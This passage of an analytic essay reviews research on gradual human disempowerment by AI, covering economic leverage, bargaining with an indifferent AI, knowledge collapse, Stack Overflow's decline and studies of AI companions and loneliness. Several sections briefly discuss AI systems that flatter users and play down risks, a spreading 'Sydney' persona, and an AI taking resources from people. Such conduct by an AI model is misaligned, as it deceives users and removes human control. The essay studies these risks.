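Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, limiting the damage it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea could flourish without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody persona called Sydney, users made it famous, and their posts became part of the training text for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The persona did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it. The cultural argument has weaker support than the economic one, since people were still choosing to read and share the posts.

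States, too, have depended on their people, even under dictators. They need workers to tax, officials to carry out orders and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need encouraged governments to educate their citizens and extend political rights. An AI-run administration and army would remove that need. The main evidence they cite is that rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people, tend to be less responsive to them.

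*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison and states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries illustrate the danger better, because their rulers share some of the oil money but give citizens little say. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore supports the claim that there is a risk, and suggests that strong institutions established beforehand can reduce it. The paper recommends taxing the use of AI now, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens.

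Such a tax could support people who had lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make them dependent on the state. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to prosper, but one funded by AI would not, and it would have power over the people who relied on its payments. More generally, when one part of society stops serving human interests, it can cause others to do the same. A company that no longer needs workers, for example, can lobby against rules protecting them and pay for media that defend its position. So people cannot count on the state to restrain the economy, or on public opinion to restrain the state.

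### Ownership, votes and AI advocates

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. It accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that somebody will own the data centres and factories. If AI systems are paid nothing, all income goes to the human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. Owners would not need to understand the economy, since an AI could invest for them. People could also continue to shape culture through what they buy, and would probably copy those who were visibly living well.

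The critic therefore expects a different danger: a few people who own capital or run governments and AI companies keep control, and everyone else loses it. According to the notes, the chance that all humans lose power while AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and with only a few countries and companies involved, they could agree to compete less fiercely. That might keep those leaders in power, but it would reassure few other people.

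Ownership may also protect people less than it appears to, because property rights depend on courts and police. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more money, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot. If the state no longer needed its citizens, they would rely on its goodwill to enforce their property rights.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of corporation through which AI agents could be held legally responsible. It answers the worry about disempowerment partly by noting that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could use those powers to tax AI and pay everyone a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but fear that politicians will take their advice, their drafts and even their understanding of the law from AI, so that voters will keep choosing leaders who decide very little. This matters much more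 if the AI serves an agency or a ruling party than if it faithfully carries out what voters want.

AI could also help people defend their interests. An AI delegate might read every planning proposal, tell a tenant which one threatened her home, and argue her case against a developer's lawyers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose such delegates as one remedy, and the critic thinks they could fix many problems of political oversight. A superintelligent delegate would be far better than any lawyer most people could afford. It would help the tenant most while officials still had some reason to listen to her.

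The disagreement is largely about whom AI would be loyal to. The critic imagines truthful assistants that pursue their users' real interests, and argues that handing decisions to them could increase people's effective control. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems that each do the job an institution gives them, and together produce a society that nobody wanted. Both could be right about the systems they have in mind. The critic also describes a more convincing version of the original argument, in which people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. The minority who still want truthful AI then lose influence, partly because they are less eager to use AI and to found AI companies.

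### What people could still bargain with

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the idea that humans and AI will cooperate because each has something to offer. He models them as two parties dividing the world's resources. Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would have if the talks failed. If an AI could take land and energy from people after failed talks, people might accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than before AI existed.

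Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and an AI that doesn't care about them would produce 30% less without their help. The AI gains by leaving them the 10%. Once it would produce only 5% less without them, it loses by doing so. Greater output doesn't change this, because 10% of a larger economy is also more to give up. The AI might still leave people their share if they could otherwise do damage worth more than the 5% it would gain by refusing, but a fixed amount of damage matters less to an AI that produces more.

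This bears on several replies to Kulveit and colleagues. Economic growth would let people live well on a smaller share of the economy, but it would not give an indifferent AI a reason to support them. A law could protect people for as long as someone enforced it, so their safety would depend on whether the enforcer cared about them. If AI remains a tool, people would be bargaining with the group that controls it, which brings back the critic's worry about concentrated power. An AI that cares about people could leave them well off without any bargain. Mohseni therefore agrees with the critic that alignment is decisive, and argues that mutual need cannot replace it.

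His conclusion rests on the assumption that AI will need people less and less. But new tasks for humans might keep appearing, which could preserve their leverage. An AI that wanted nothing people have could also leave them alone, and people would then lose nothing if talks failed. How much an AI must care about people also depends on its goals. It has to care almost perfectly if it always has a use for more resources and values them more as it becomes more capable, but much less if its wants are limited.

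Even if the AI needs humanity as a whole, that may not protect individual people. If it can buy the same help from any of several groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere keep their bargaining power. For example, a company with a monopoly on advanced chips might do well while everyone else depended on the AI's goodwill.

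The critic suggests waiting to address gradual disempowerment until it starts, because people will understand it better by then and will have powerful AI to help them respond. But Mohseni's model supports binding AI, or the people who control it, to future terms while humans can still halt AI development, because any later agreement will reflect humans' weaker position. Ana had a similar choice on a smaller scale. She could have insisted on a fixed price in her first month, when she would have lost 20 pages by leaving. After three years, the provider knows that she would lose 47.

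## What happens to shared knowledge when people stop working things out

Ana, the invented translator, used to post her solutions on a translators' forum. When a new Spanish tax had no English name, she might spend an hour finding a good one, which hundreds of colleagues could then use. Now the AI gives her a term in a second and she posts nothing. One missing post makes no difference, but if most translators stop posting, the forum falls behind the law, and the remaining contributors have less reason to visit or add to it. This is a small case of knowledge collapse, in which people stop making the effort that renews a society's shared human knowledge, and the resulting decline reinforces itself.

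### How the model works

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this worry. The model divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as how soon an investor will need her money, concerns one person's situation. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more when people also have the other. The model takes this to an extreme by assuming that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, as when a doctor notes every symptom but has no idea what the disease is.

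Solving a problem produces both knowledge specific to that problem and general knowledge. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own program and also learns something about the software that could help others. She decides how hard to try based only on the repair, because her contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her own future.

The AI in the model supplies only context-specific knowledge. It tells the engineer what to change in her program, so she has less to gain from investigating the bug herself. General knowledge increases effort, because people who understand the software gain more from studying their own case.

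General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases, laws and software appear. The model measures it by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. Let *X* be the precision now, *E* the precision that people's effort adds, and *D* the uncertainty that changes in the world add each period. Then the precision in the next period, *X*′, follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *D*

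In an invented example, *D* is 0.25 and *X* starts at 2. If effort adds 2 each period, *X* stays at 2. If effort stops, *X* falls to 1.33 after one period and to 1 after two, so half the knowledge is lost even though nobody has forgotten anything.

### When knowledge collapses

Whether a decline in shared knowledge leads to further decline depends on how much people cut their effort when it becomes less rewarding, which economists call the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for a little extra effort makes people cut their effort by about a third.

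In the model, the dividing line is an elasticity of 4. If hardly any general knowledge is left, and people are doing just enough to maintain it when the stock halves, a quarter of their earlier effort would maintain what remains. But the smaller stock also makes effort less rewarding. With an elasticity of 2, people only halve their effort, so knowledge recovers, but with an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge shrinks further.

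Below 4, knowledge therefore always settles at some positive level, although a more accurate AI lowers that level. Above 4, there is a tipping point. A community keeps most of its knowledge if it starts above that point and loses all of it if it starts below. As the AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the stable level falls until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, the community loses all its knowledge, however much it started with.

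A much simpler version of the paper's model shows why it can be hard for people to go back to learning once they stop. Let *G* be shared knowledge and *a* the accuracy of AI, both between 0 and 1. People make the effort to learn only if *G*(1 − *a*) exceeds 0.2. *G* stays level while they learn and falls by 10% each period when they stop.

| Situation | *G* | *a* | *G*(1 − *a*) | Do people make the effort? |
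|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.24 | Yes |
| The AI improves | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.16 | No |
| Five periods later | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.09 | No |
| The AI returns to its old accuracy | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0.14 | No |

Going back after one period would have worked, because *G* would still have been 0.72. After five periods, the AI's accuracy would have to drop below about 58% before anyone resumed working things out. After 14 periods, people would not resume even if the AI disappeared.

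### Why more accurate AI can leave people worse off

More accurate AI advice helps the people who get it, but each improvement helps less than the last because advice that is nearly always right has little room to improve. Meanwhile, the harm from losing general knowledge grows, because each further loss hurts more when little is left. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, people's welfare peaks at some limited level of accuracy and falls beyond it.

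Even when the elasticity is below 4, effort fades as the AI's advice approaches perfection, general knowledge fades with it, and welfare falls towards zero. A low elasticity means only that knowledge would recover if the AI became less accurate again. A superintelligence would therefore be the worst case if the model's other assumptions held.

The paper's remedy is to make AI advice less accurate on purpose. Regulators would first suppress the advice entirely so that people rebuild their knowledge, then allow it up to the accuracy that is best for welfare. The first step works only if knowledge is still above the tipping point that applies without AI, which in the toy version means acting within 13 periods. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no company wants to degrade its own product and that governments would struggle to enforce a worldwide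 limit. Patients would also have to accept worse medical advice for the sake of later generations. A more attractive option in the model is to get better at pooling what people learn, which always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples.

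### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best evidence that people have stopped contributing comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that posts there fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly. Relative to these sites, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter after six months. The true effect may be larger, because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too.

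The lost posts were not just trivial ones. If mainly bad questions had disappeared, readers' votes on the remaining posts would have changed, but they hardly did. Studies disagree about who left. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that people who had posted before cut back noticeably, including those with more than 100 earlier posts, while first-time posts fell only slightly. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp fall in posts by new users. According to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), a study of seven related communities found that the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half where AI answers best, while the regulars mostly stayed. But The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors in which the most respected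 ones withdrew at an accelerating rate. Losing experts reduces the supply of answers immediately, whereas the effect of losing newcomers comes later, when fewer people have become experts.

Since then, people have almost stopped asking questions on the site. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, counts 969 new questions in September 2026, compared with 109,120 in November 2022. AI is not the only cause, since the number had already fallen by nearly half from its 2014 peak before ChatGPT existed, and many programmers blame moderators who treated beginners harshly. Nobody can say exactly how much of the later fall AI caused, because users of the comparison sites now have capable AI too. The count also leaves out people who only read. The site still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions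 in July* (2026). The missing knowledge will be about new things, such as the faults of software released this year.

Kallel and El Louadi offer another explanation for the decline. Programmers may be reasoning as much as before, but in private chats and company documents that researchers cannot see. A count of public posts can't distinguish this from a real loss of effort. If this explanation is right, the model's account of effort is wrong, but the public still loses access to that reasoning. Cornelißen points out that five colleagues may now each ask an AI the same question and get five slightly different answers, none of which helps the next person. An AI company could pass the lessons on by training its next model on those conversations, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that the conversations then belong to that company, and its competitors cannot learn from them.

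Stack Overflow, which has an obvious interest in the claim, argues that people now reach its knowledge differently and that the knowledge has not disappeared. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a company statement that 64% of developers in its survey visit less often for simple questions, and that developers also report asking more advanced ones. The company has also opened an exchange where AI agents share and check solutions with one another, which might keep public answers current with little human effort.

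There is no sign yet that the whole cycle is happening. Kallel and El Louadi read the model as predicting that AI advice will eventually deteriorate in fields where people stop contributing, because AI draws on those contributions. They say the model would be weakened if this prediction failed. Programming should be among the first fields to show this decline, but AI became much better at it while the number of questions fell sharply. One likely reason is that AI can learn from its own attempts by running a program to check whether it works. Fields without such tests may be more vulnerable. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model what happens when AI trained on the output of earlier AI becomes less accurate and less varied. In their model, the effect on welfare depends on how severe this decay is and how much incentive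 people have to do the task without AI.

### One AI for everyone or many local ones

If people increasingly learn from one another through AI, what they come to believe will depend heavily on how the AI combines what they know. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one piece of imperfect evidence, then repeatedly average their opinion with those of the people they listen to. An AI trains on everyone's current opinions, and people also give its answer some weight. Ideally, the resulting opinions would give equal weight to each person's original evidence.

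Suppose 100 people want to know how many tonnes of fish they can safely take from a lake. The evidence of 80 people on the north shore averages 60 tonnes, and that of 20 on the south shore averages 110, so the ideal estimate is 70. But the northerners write more online, so the AI gives them 90% of the weight instead of 80% and answers 65. People move their estimates towards 65 and post their new opinions, and the AI trains on those posts as if they were fresh evidence.

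The faster the AI retrains, the more of its own influence it absorbs. When its developers don't know exactly who listens to whom, some ways of weighting people's opinions reliably improve on having no AI if it retrains slowly, but none do if it retrains fast enough. Giving extra weight to the minority can help in a moderately divided society but can backfire in a very divided one.

Several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning in all the environments the paper considers, because an error about fishing does not spread to medicine. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. In the knowledge-collapse model, by contrast, wider pooling always helps, because each contribution is new evidence that someone worked for. In the aggregation model, nobody learns anything new from the world after the start, so the AI can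 only repeat what people already believe. A superintelligence might recognise which of those beliefs came from its own earlier answers, and run experiments to find out what is true. The aggregation model allows for neither, so it is a better guide to today's chatbots than to a superintelligence.

### People the model leaves out

The most basic criticism of the knowledge-collapse model is that a self-sustaining collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. A surgeon has to train for years whatever the AI can do, and remains liable for mistakes, so her effort may hardly change, while someone choosing a phone contract may stop comparing offers at once. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that professional standards make effort less elastic, but their model gives everyone the same elasticity.

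Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating people's response by tracking public contributions as firms introduce AI assistants at different times. They caution that this would not isolate the model's elasticity and would capture short-term reactions, while collapse depends on long-term ones. People might also put the time they save into other work that adds to public knowledge. An AI could even increase how much each person shares, for instance by turning an engineer's quick repair into a clear public note.

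Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for assuming that everyone is identical and giving no one the job of teaching. She draws on anthropological research suggesting that humans evolved long lives partly because grandmothers helped raise the young and pass on what they knew. People in this role don't teach to solve their own problems, so they have no reason to stop when AI can solve those problems. If even a small group keeps contributing in this way, general knowledge in the model cannot fall to zero.

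That is a good reply to the claim that all knowledge would vanish, but it could still settle at a low level. Older teachers also need to have learned by doing the work themselves. A retired engineer can teach because she spent forty years tracking down bugs. If people who are twenty today never do that, they will have much less to pass on at seventy. Older teachers would then delay the decline by a generation or two, which is valuable if society uses the time to find other ways of training the young.

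### If the AI makes the discoveries

The model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is its most important assumption when considering a superintelligence, which would by definition do better research than the best scientists. Kallel and El Louadi consider the assumption the model's weakest point even for existing systems. They cite AlphaFold, an AI whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use.

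Acemoglu and colleagues test the assumption by letting AI produce some general knowledge. More accurate personal advice still reduces human effort, but general knowledge no longer falls to zero. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, public knowledge will still erode unless AI's contribution is very strong. A superintelligence's contribution presumably would be. In the earlier example, people maintained a stock of 2 by adding 2 each period. An AI that added the same amount could maintain the stock without them. An AI that added 12 each period would raise it to about 3.2, close to the maximum of 4 that the changing world allows.

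The paper's most alarming result, that welfare sinks towards zero, also depends on people needing general knowledge to benefit from advice. Daniel, the invented cancer patient, does not need to understand tumours to take the right tablet. If a superintelligence made the discoveries and applied them to his case, he could do very well while knowing nothing about either. Welfare would then not sink towards zero, at least as the model measures it.

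But the model treats general knowledge as something everyone can read and use freely, so it cannot distinguish what is on record from what people understand. If a superintelligence published a free, correct theory of how cancers spread, in 10,000 pages that no person had worked through, the stock of knowledge would grow but human understanding would not, because nobody could explain the theory, extend it, or say where it might fail. If oncologists then stopped studying because the AI's theory was better than theirs, human understanding would fall even as the stock of knowledge grew.

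Most people already understand very little of what they depend on. Few passengers could explain why a plane stays up, but thousands of engineers can, and the public can compare their opinions. With a superintelligence, there might be whole fields that no human understood, and people could only check one AI's work by using another AI. In mathematics, a computer can confirm that every step of a proof is valid even if few people understand it. No comparable check exists for a theory of what causes crime, so a government that acted on an AI's theory would be taking it on trust.

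A loss of understanding could reinforce itself, much as in the toy model. As fewer people understood a subject, learners would have fewer teachers and colleagues, and less reason to begin. However, a superintelligence could also teach, which would make this decline easier to reverse than the one in the model. A student who wanted to understand cancer in 2090 could ask for a course made for her, even if the last human oncologist had retired decades before. She would need a reason to spend years on it, an AI that explained honestly, and a subject simple enough for a human mind. Some discoveries may be too complex for people to understand, whatever they do.

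Some shared knowledge is about people themselves, and a superintelligence working alone would have less to offer there. Acemoglu and colleagues note that people who study finance often find out what they want from their money along the way. Societies can learn what they want in a similar way, by arguing. Suppose people could talk to a convincing imitation of a dead parent, and a society had to decide whether companies may sell one to a grieving child. If everyone discusses this privately with an AI, each may reach a thoughtful opinion without hearing a neighbour's reasons. The AI could perhaps predict what people would have agreed on after ten years of public argument. But people who had not had that argument might see no reason to accept the result, or to live by it when it went against them.

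## Whether people would still need each other

Ana, the hypothetical translator, used her forum to look up Spanish tax terms, but she also got to know colleagues there, one of whom might later have sent her a client or lent her a spare room. Now that an AI answers her questions in a second, she has little reason to meet them.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2025) fears that advanced AI could weaken solidarity and cooperation across whole societies, even while doing exactly what people ask. He thinks both rest on people's need for one another. In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, based on a short talk that he calls speculative, he expects the biggest effects to come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well".

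Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. People help one another, behave well and form ties partly because they need other people's help, knowledge and company.
2. A superintelligence would supply these things better than people can.
3. People would then turn to one another less.
4. Nothing else would keep their ties and good behaviour as strong as before.

Needing each other's help can give even selfish neighbours a reason to keep helping. Suppose two neighbours each expect to want the other's help ten more times. Helping takes one hour and saves the other person three, and if either refuses, the favours stop for good. Someone who refuses today loses 30 hours of future help and saves only 11 hours of giving it, one today and ten later. Now suppose an AI does most of each job, so that a neighbour's help saves only one hour beyond what the AI saves. Someone who refuses then loses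 10 hours of help and still saves 11. A purely selfish neighbour would stop helping, even though the AI can't yet do the whole job.

Losing the favours that neighbours do for each other would do little harm in itself, because the AI does most of that work. But neighbours who swap favours may also notice when one of them falls ill, or join forces against a landlord, and they could lose those benefits too if the favours stopped.

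People sometimes treat others well without expecting anything in return. They tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and look after parents who no longer recognise them. Needing each other is almost certainly one reason people behave well, but nobody knows how much good behaviour would remain without that need.

### Asking an AI instead of a person

Researchers can test whether AI makes people turn to one another less by having them stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to do so for either one day or two weeks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical help rather than companionship: 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations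 concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt better supported. Their mood and general well-being did not detectably change. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

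When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. About 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42% reported little or no change. So AI replacing human help seems to be only part of the explanation.

The effects were small and the trial had weaknesses. Participants knew how long they would go without AI, and some may have treated two weeks without it as a special occasion to see friends. All had agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who needed it most. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), although the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this.

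If the effect is real, better AI would probably not remove it, because AI mistakes don't cause it. Today people sometimes ask a colleague for a second opinion when an AI's answer seems doubtful, and a superintelligence would give fewer doubtful answers. People who had used ChatGPT for longer also became less lonely when they stopped using it. Perhaps they had lost the habit of asking others, but long-standing users may differ in other ways.

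At work, AI can replace colleagues as collaborators as well as sources of answers. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could chat, write text and choose images. Those working with AI produced 50% more advertisements each. Social and emotional messages, such as those that build rapport or express concern, made up a 23% larger share of messages in human teams than in human-AI teams.

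However, people paired with AI sent 56% more messages of all kinds, so a rough calculation (1.56 ÷ 1.23) suggests that they sent about a quarter more social messages. But friendly messages to an AI don't begin a friendship with a colleague. Ju and Aral also found that pairs of people who chatted more about personal matters were more productive, while people who did so with an AI were less productive. Some friendliness at work may therefore be a way of getting the work done, as Williams's argument requires. The experiment paired strangers for a single task, so it could not show what happens to colleagues who have known one another for years.

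### AI as company

People might need others less for practical help but still need them for company. Many studies find that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier, but lonely people may use them more. A man whose wife has just left him might talk to a chatbot every night and grow lonelier in the same month without the chatbot causing it.

In the best-known trial of chatbots' social effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a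 chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, meaning that they felt they needed it or were distressed without it. This held even among people with similar scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and comparing people with similar starting scores doesn't account for an event halfway through the study, such as a separation, that could make someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot. The differences between the randomly assigned versions of the chatbot were small. For example, after adjustment for time spent, users of either voice version scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower for loneliness than text users, on a scale from 1 to 4.

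A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has the same difficulty. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The study measured time with others only in that second survey, so it can't show whether people saw less of their friends because they used chatbots or turned to chatbots because they already saw less of their friends. The links were also weak, and 63% of the original participants had dropped out.

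In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's friendliness affects people. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones made people sadder about conversations ending and more interested in having an AI companion in future, each by 6 points out of 100. The warmth made no detectable difference to loneliness or emotional health.

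People also found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, 23% of all participants came to want their AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. This was about 4 percentage points more common with warm versions than with cold ones. The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off.

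These results do not show that AI companions cure loneliness or make social life collapse. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. With so few people, however, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

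AI could also change what people expect from their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems with an AI that either agreed with them or stayed neutral. After one conversation, those with the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people.

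Removing the flattery might not remove this effect. In Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis, satisfaction fell because the AI nearly matched friends and family at making people feel understood. This is a statistical explanation that they did not test directly. If it is right, an honest superintelligence could also lower people's satisfaction by understanding them better than their friends do.

The trials are a poor guide to how appealing a superintelligence would be as company. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used a smaller model from 2024. People may tire of a chatbot's warmth because it becomes predictable, but a far more capable companion might keep surprising them for years.

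### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some people had already become attached to weaker AI systems by August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users who protested under the slogan #keep4o called the old model a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and its successors "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that it would also stop offering the model to outside developers.

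*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who wrote of mourning and betrayal. One, who had named the chatbot Hugh and wished for a chance to say goodbye, wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English just after the switch. One Japanese user had cried all morning, while others complained only that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself. These comments show how strongly some people felt, but not how common the grief was, because people who didn't mind had little reason to post.

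The protests suggest that people may not always move to whichever companion serves them best. OpenAI had offered a newer model, and these users wanted the old one back. Some may just have found GPT-5 worse company, while others may have been attached to the old companion itself. A superintelligence could separate these motives by imitating GPT-4o perfectly. Users who wanted a service would accept the imitation, but those attached to a particular companion, such as Hugh, might refuse it, as most people would presumably refuse a perfect imitation of their sister.

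The users also had no say in the loss. Human friends die or move away, but no company can take them all away on the same day. Someone whose only confidant is an AI depends on its provider in an unusually painful way.

### Reasons people might stay close

Without an AI companion, some people might have no one to talk to. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI companions eased loneliness or made users feel heard. The trials that found no benefit mostly recruited ordinary adults, many of whom already had friends, so they are weak evidence about a widower who speaks to nobody for days. A good AI companion could help him a great deal even if it didn't help the average user.

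AI might also help shy people practise talking to others. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people became much better at responding with empathy when an AI commented on their attempts. Chatbots can encourage people to see others. An automated analysis of the trial by Fang and colleagues found that about 23% of ChatGPT's text messages reminded users of the value of human connection. But participants who socialised little at the start ended up socialising even less if the researchers had assigned them personal topics instead of letting them choose. That was one of many comparisons, so it could be a fluke. Still, using AI to coach people for conversations with others looks more promising than using it to replace those conversations.

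More generally, some people hope that AI will save time that they can spend together. Zhao and colleagues' trial is evidence against this for today's users, because participants saw more of other people when they went without AI, and their working hours did not detectably change. A superintelligence could free far more time by doing whole jobs. Parents might then have every afternoon with their children. But many adults see most of their acquaintances at work, and would need other reasons to meet.

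The deepest objection to Williams's argument is that people do not value their closest ties for the services they provide. The Prindle Institute describes Aristotle's distinction between friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure, and on care for each other's well-being and growth. AI can easily replace a useful acquaintance, and may come to replace an amusing one. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius says that the best friendships are good for their own sake and that mutual care is crucial to them. For example, a woman who visits her brother in hospital knows that the nurses and the AI are looking after him, but she goes because he is her brother, and he is glad that she came.

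One view is that people need to matter to someone, and an AI can meet that need only if it really cares. Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher quoted in the University of Toronto's *AI in the friend zone*, thinks a genuine relationship requires two conscious moral agents who recognise each other as worthy of care. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be conscious, but people may form their own opinion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm AI raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. If people became convinced that an AI cared about them, they might feel that it met their need to matter, even if it did not actually care.

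People may also keep paying one another for a human presence. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect part of human work to move to activities valued for status, human connection and coordination. For instance, a family might want a person to lead a funeral even if an AI could write a better speech. People would still need each other in this way, as long as customers could pay.

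The best friendships often begin as useful ones. Two parents might share the school run for a year before they discover that they like each other. If self-driving cars take the children instead, the parents lose that chance to become friends. AI could therefore leave people's existing friendships intact but leave the next generation with fewer. That need not happen, since people also meet through choirs, football and religion, where company is much of the point. But shy people who would never join a choir may still meet a neighbour through a practical need, such as borrowing a ladder.

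Affection protects strangers much less than it protects friends and family. A surgeon and a bus driver may never meet, but as long as they rely on each other's work, each has a selfish reason to want the other healthy, trained and reasonably content. If AI did both jobs, that reason would disappear, and they would have to care about each other on principle or as fellow citizens. Many people do care in this way, and some might care more if they no longer competed for jobs. The trials measured loneliness, attachment and time spent with others over a few weeks, but none tested whether people who need strangers less become less willing to pay for hospitals that treat them.

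## People already surpassed by AI: Go players and mathematicians

Professional Go players have lived since 2016 with machines that play better than they do. Mathematicians have been in the same position since 2026, when AI began solving famous open problems in quick succession. Both groups had spent years learning a difficult skill before AI surpassed them.

### How Go players improved

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Leela, the first open program of the same kind, came out in February 2017. Professionals soon trained heavily with such programs.

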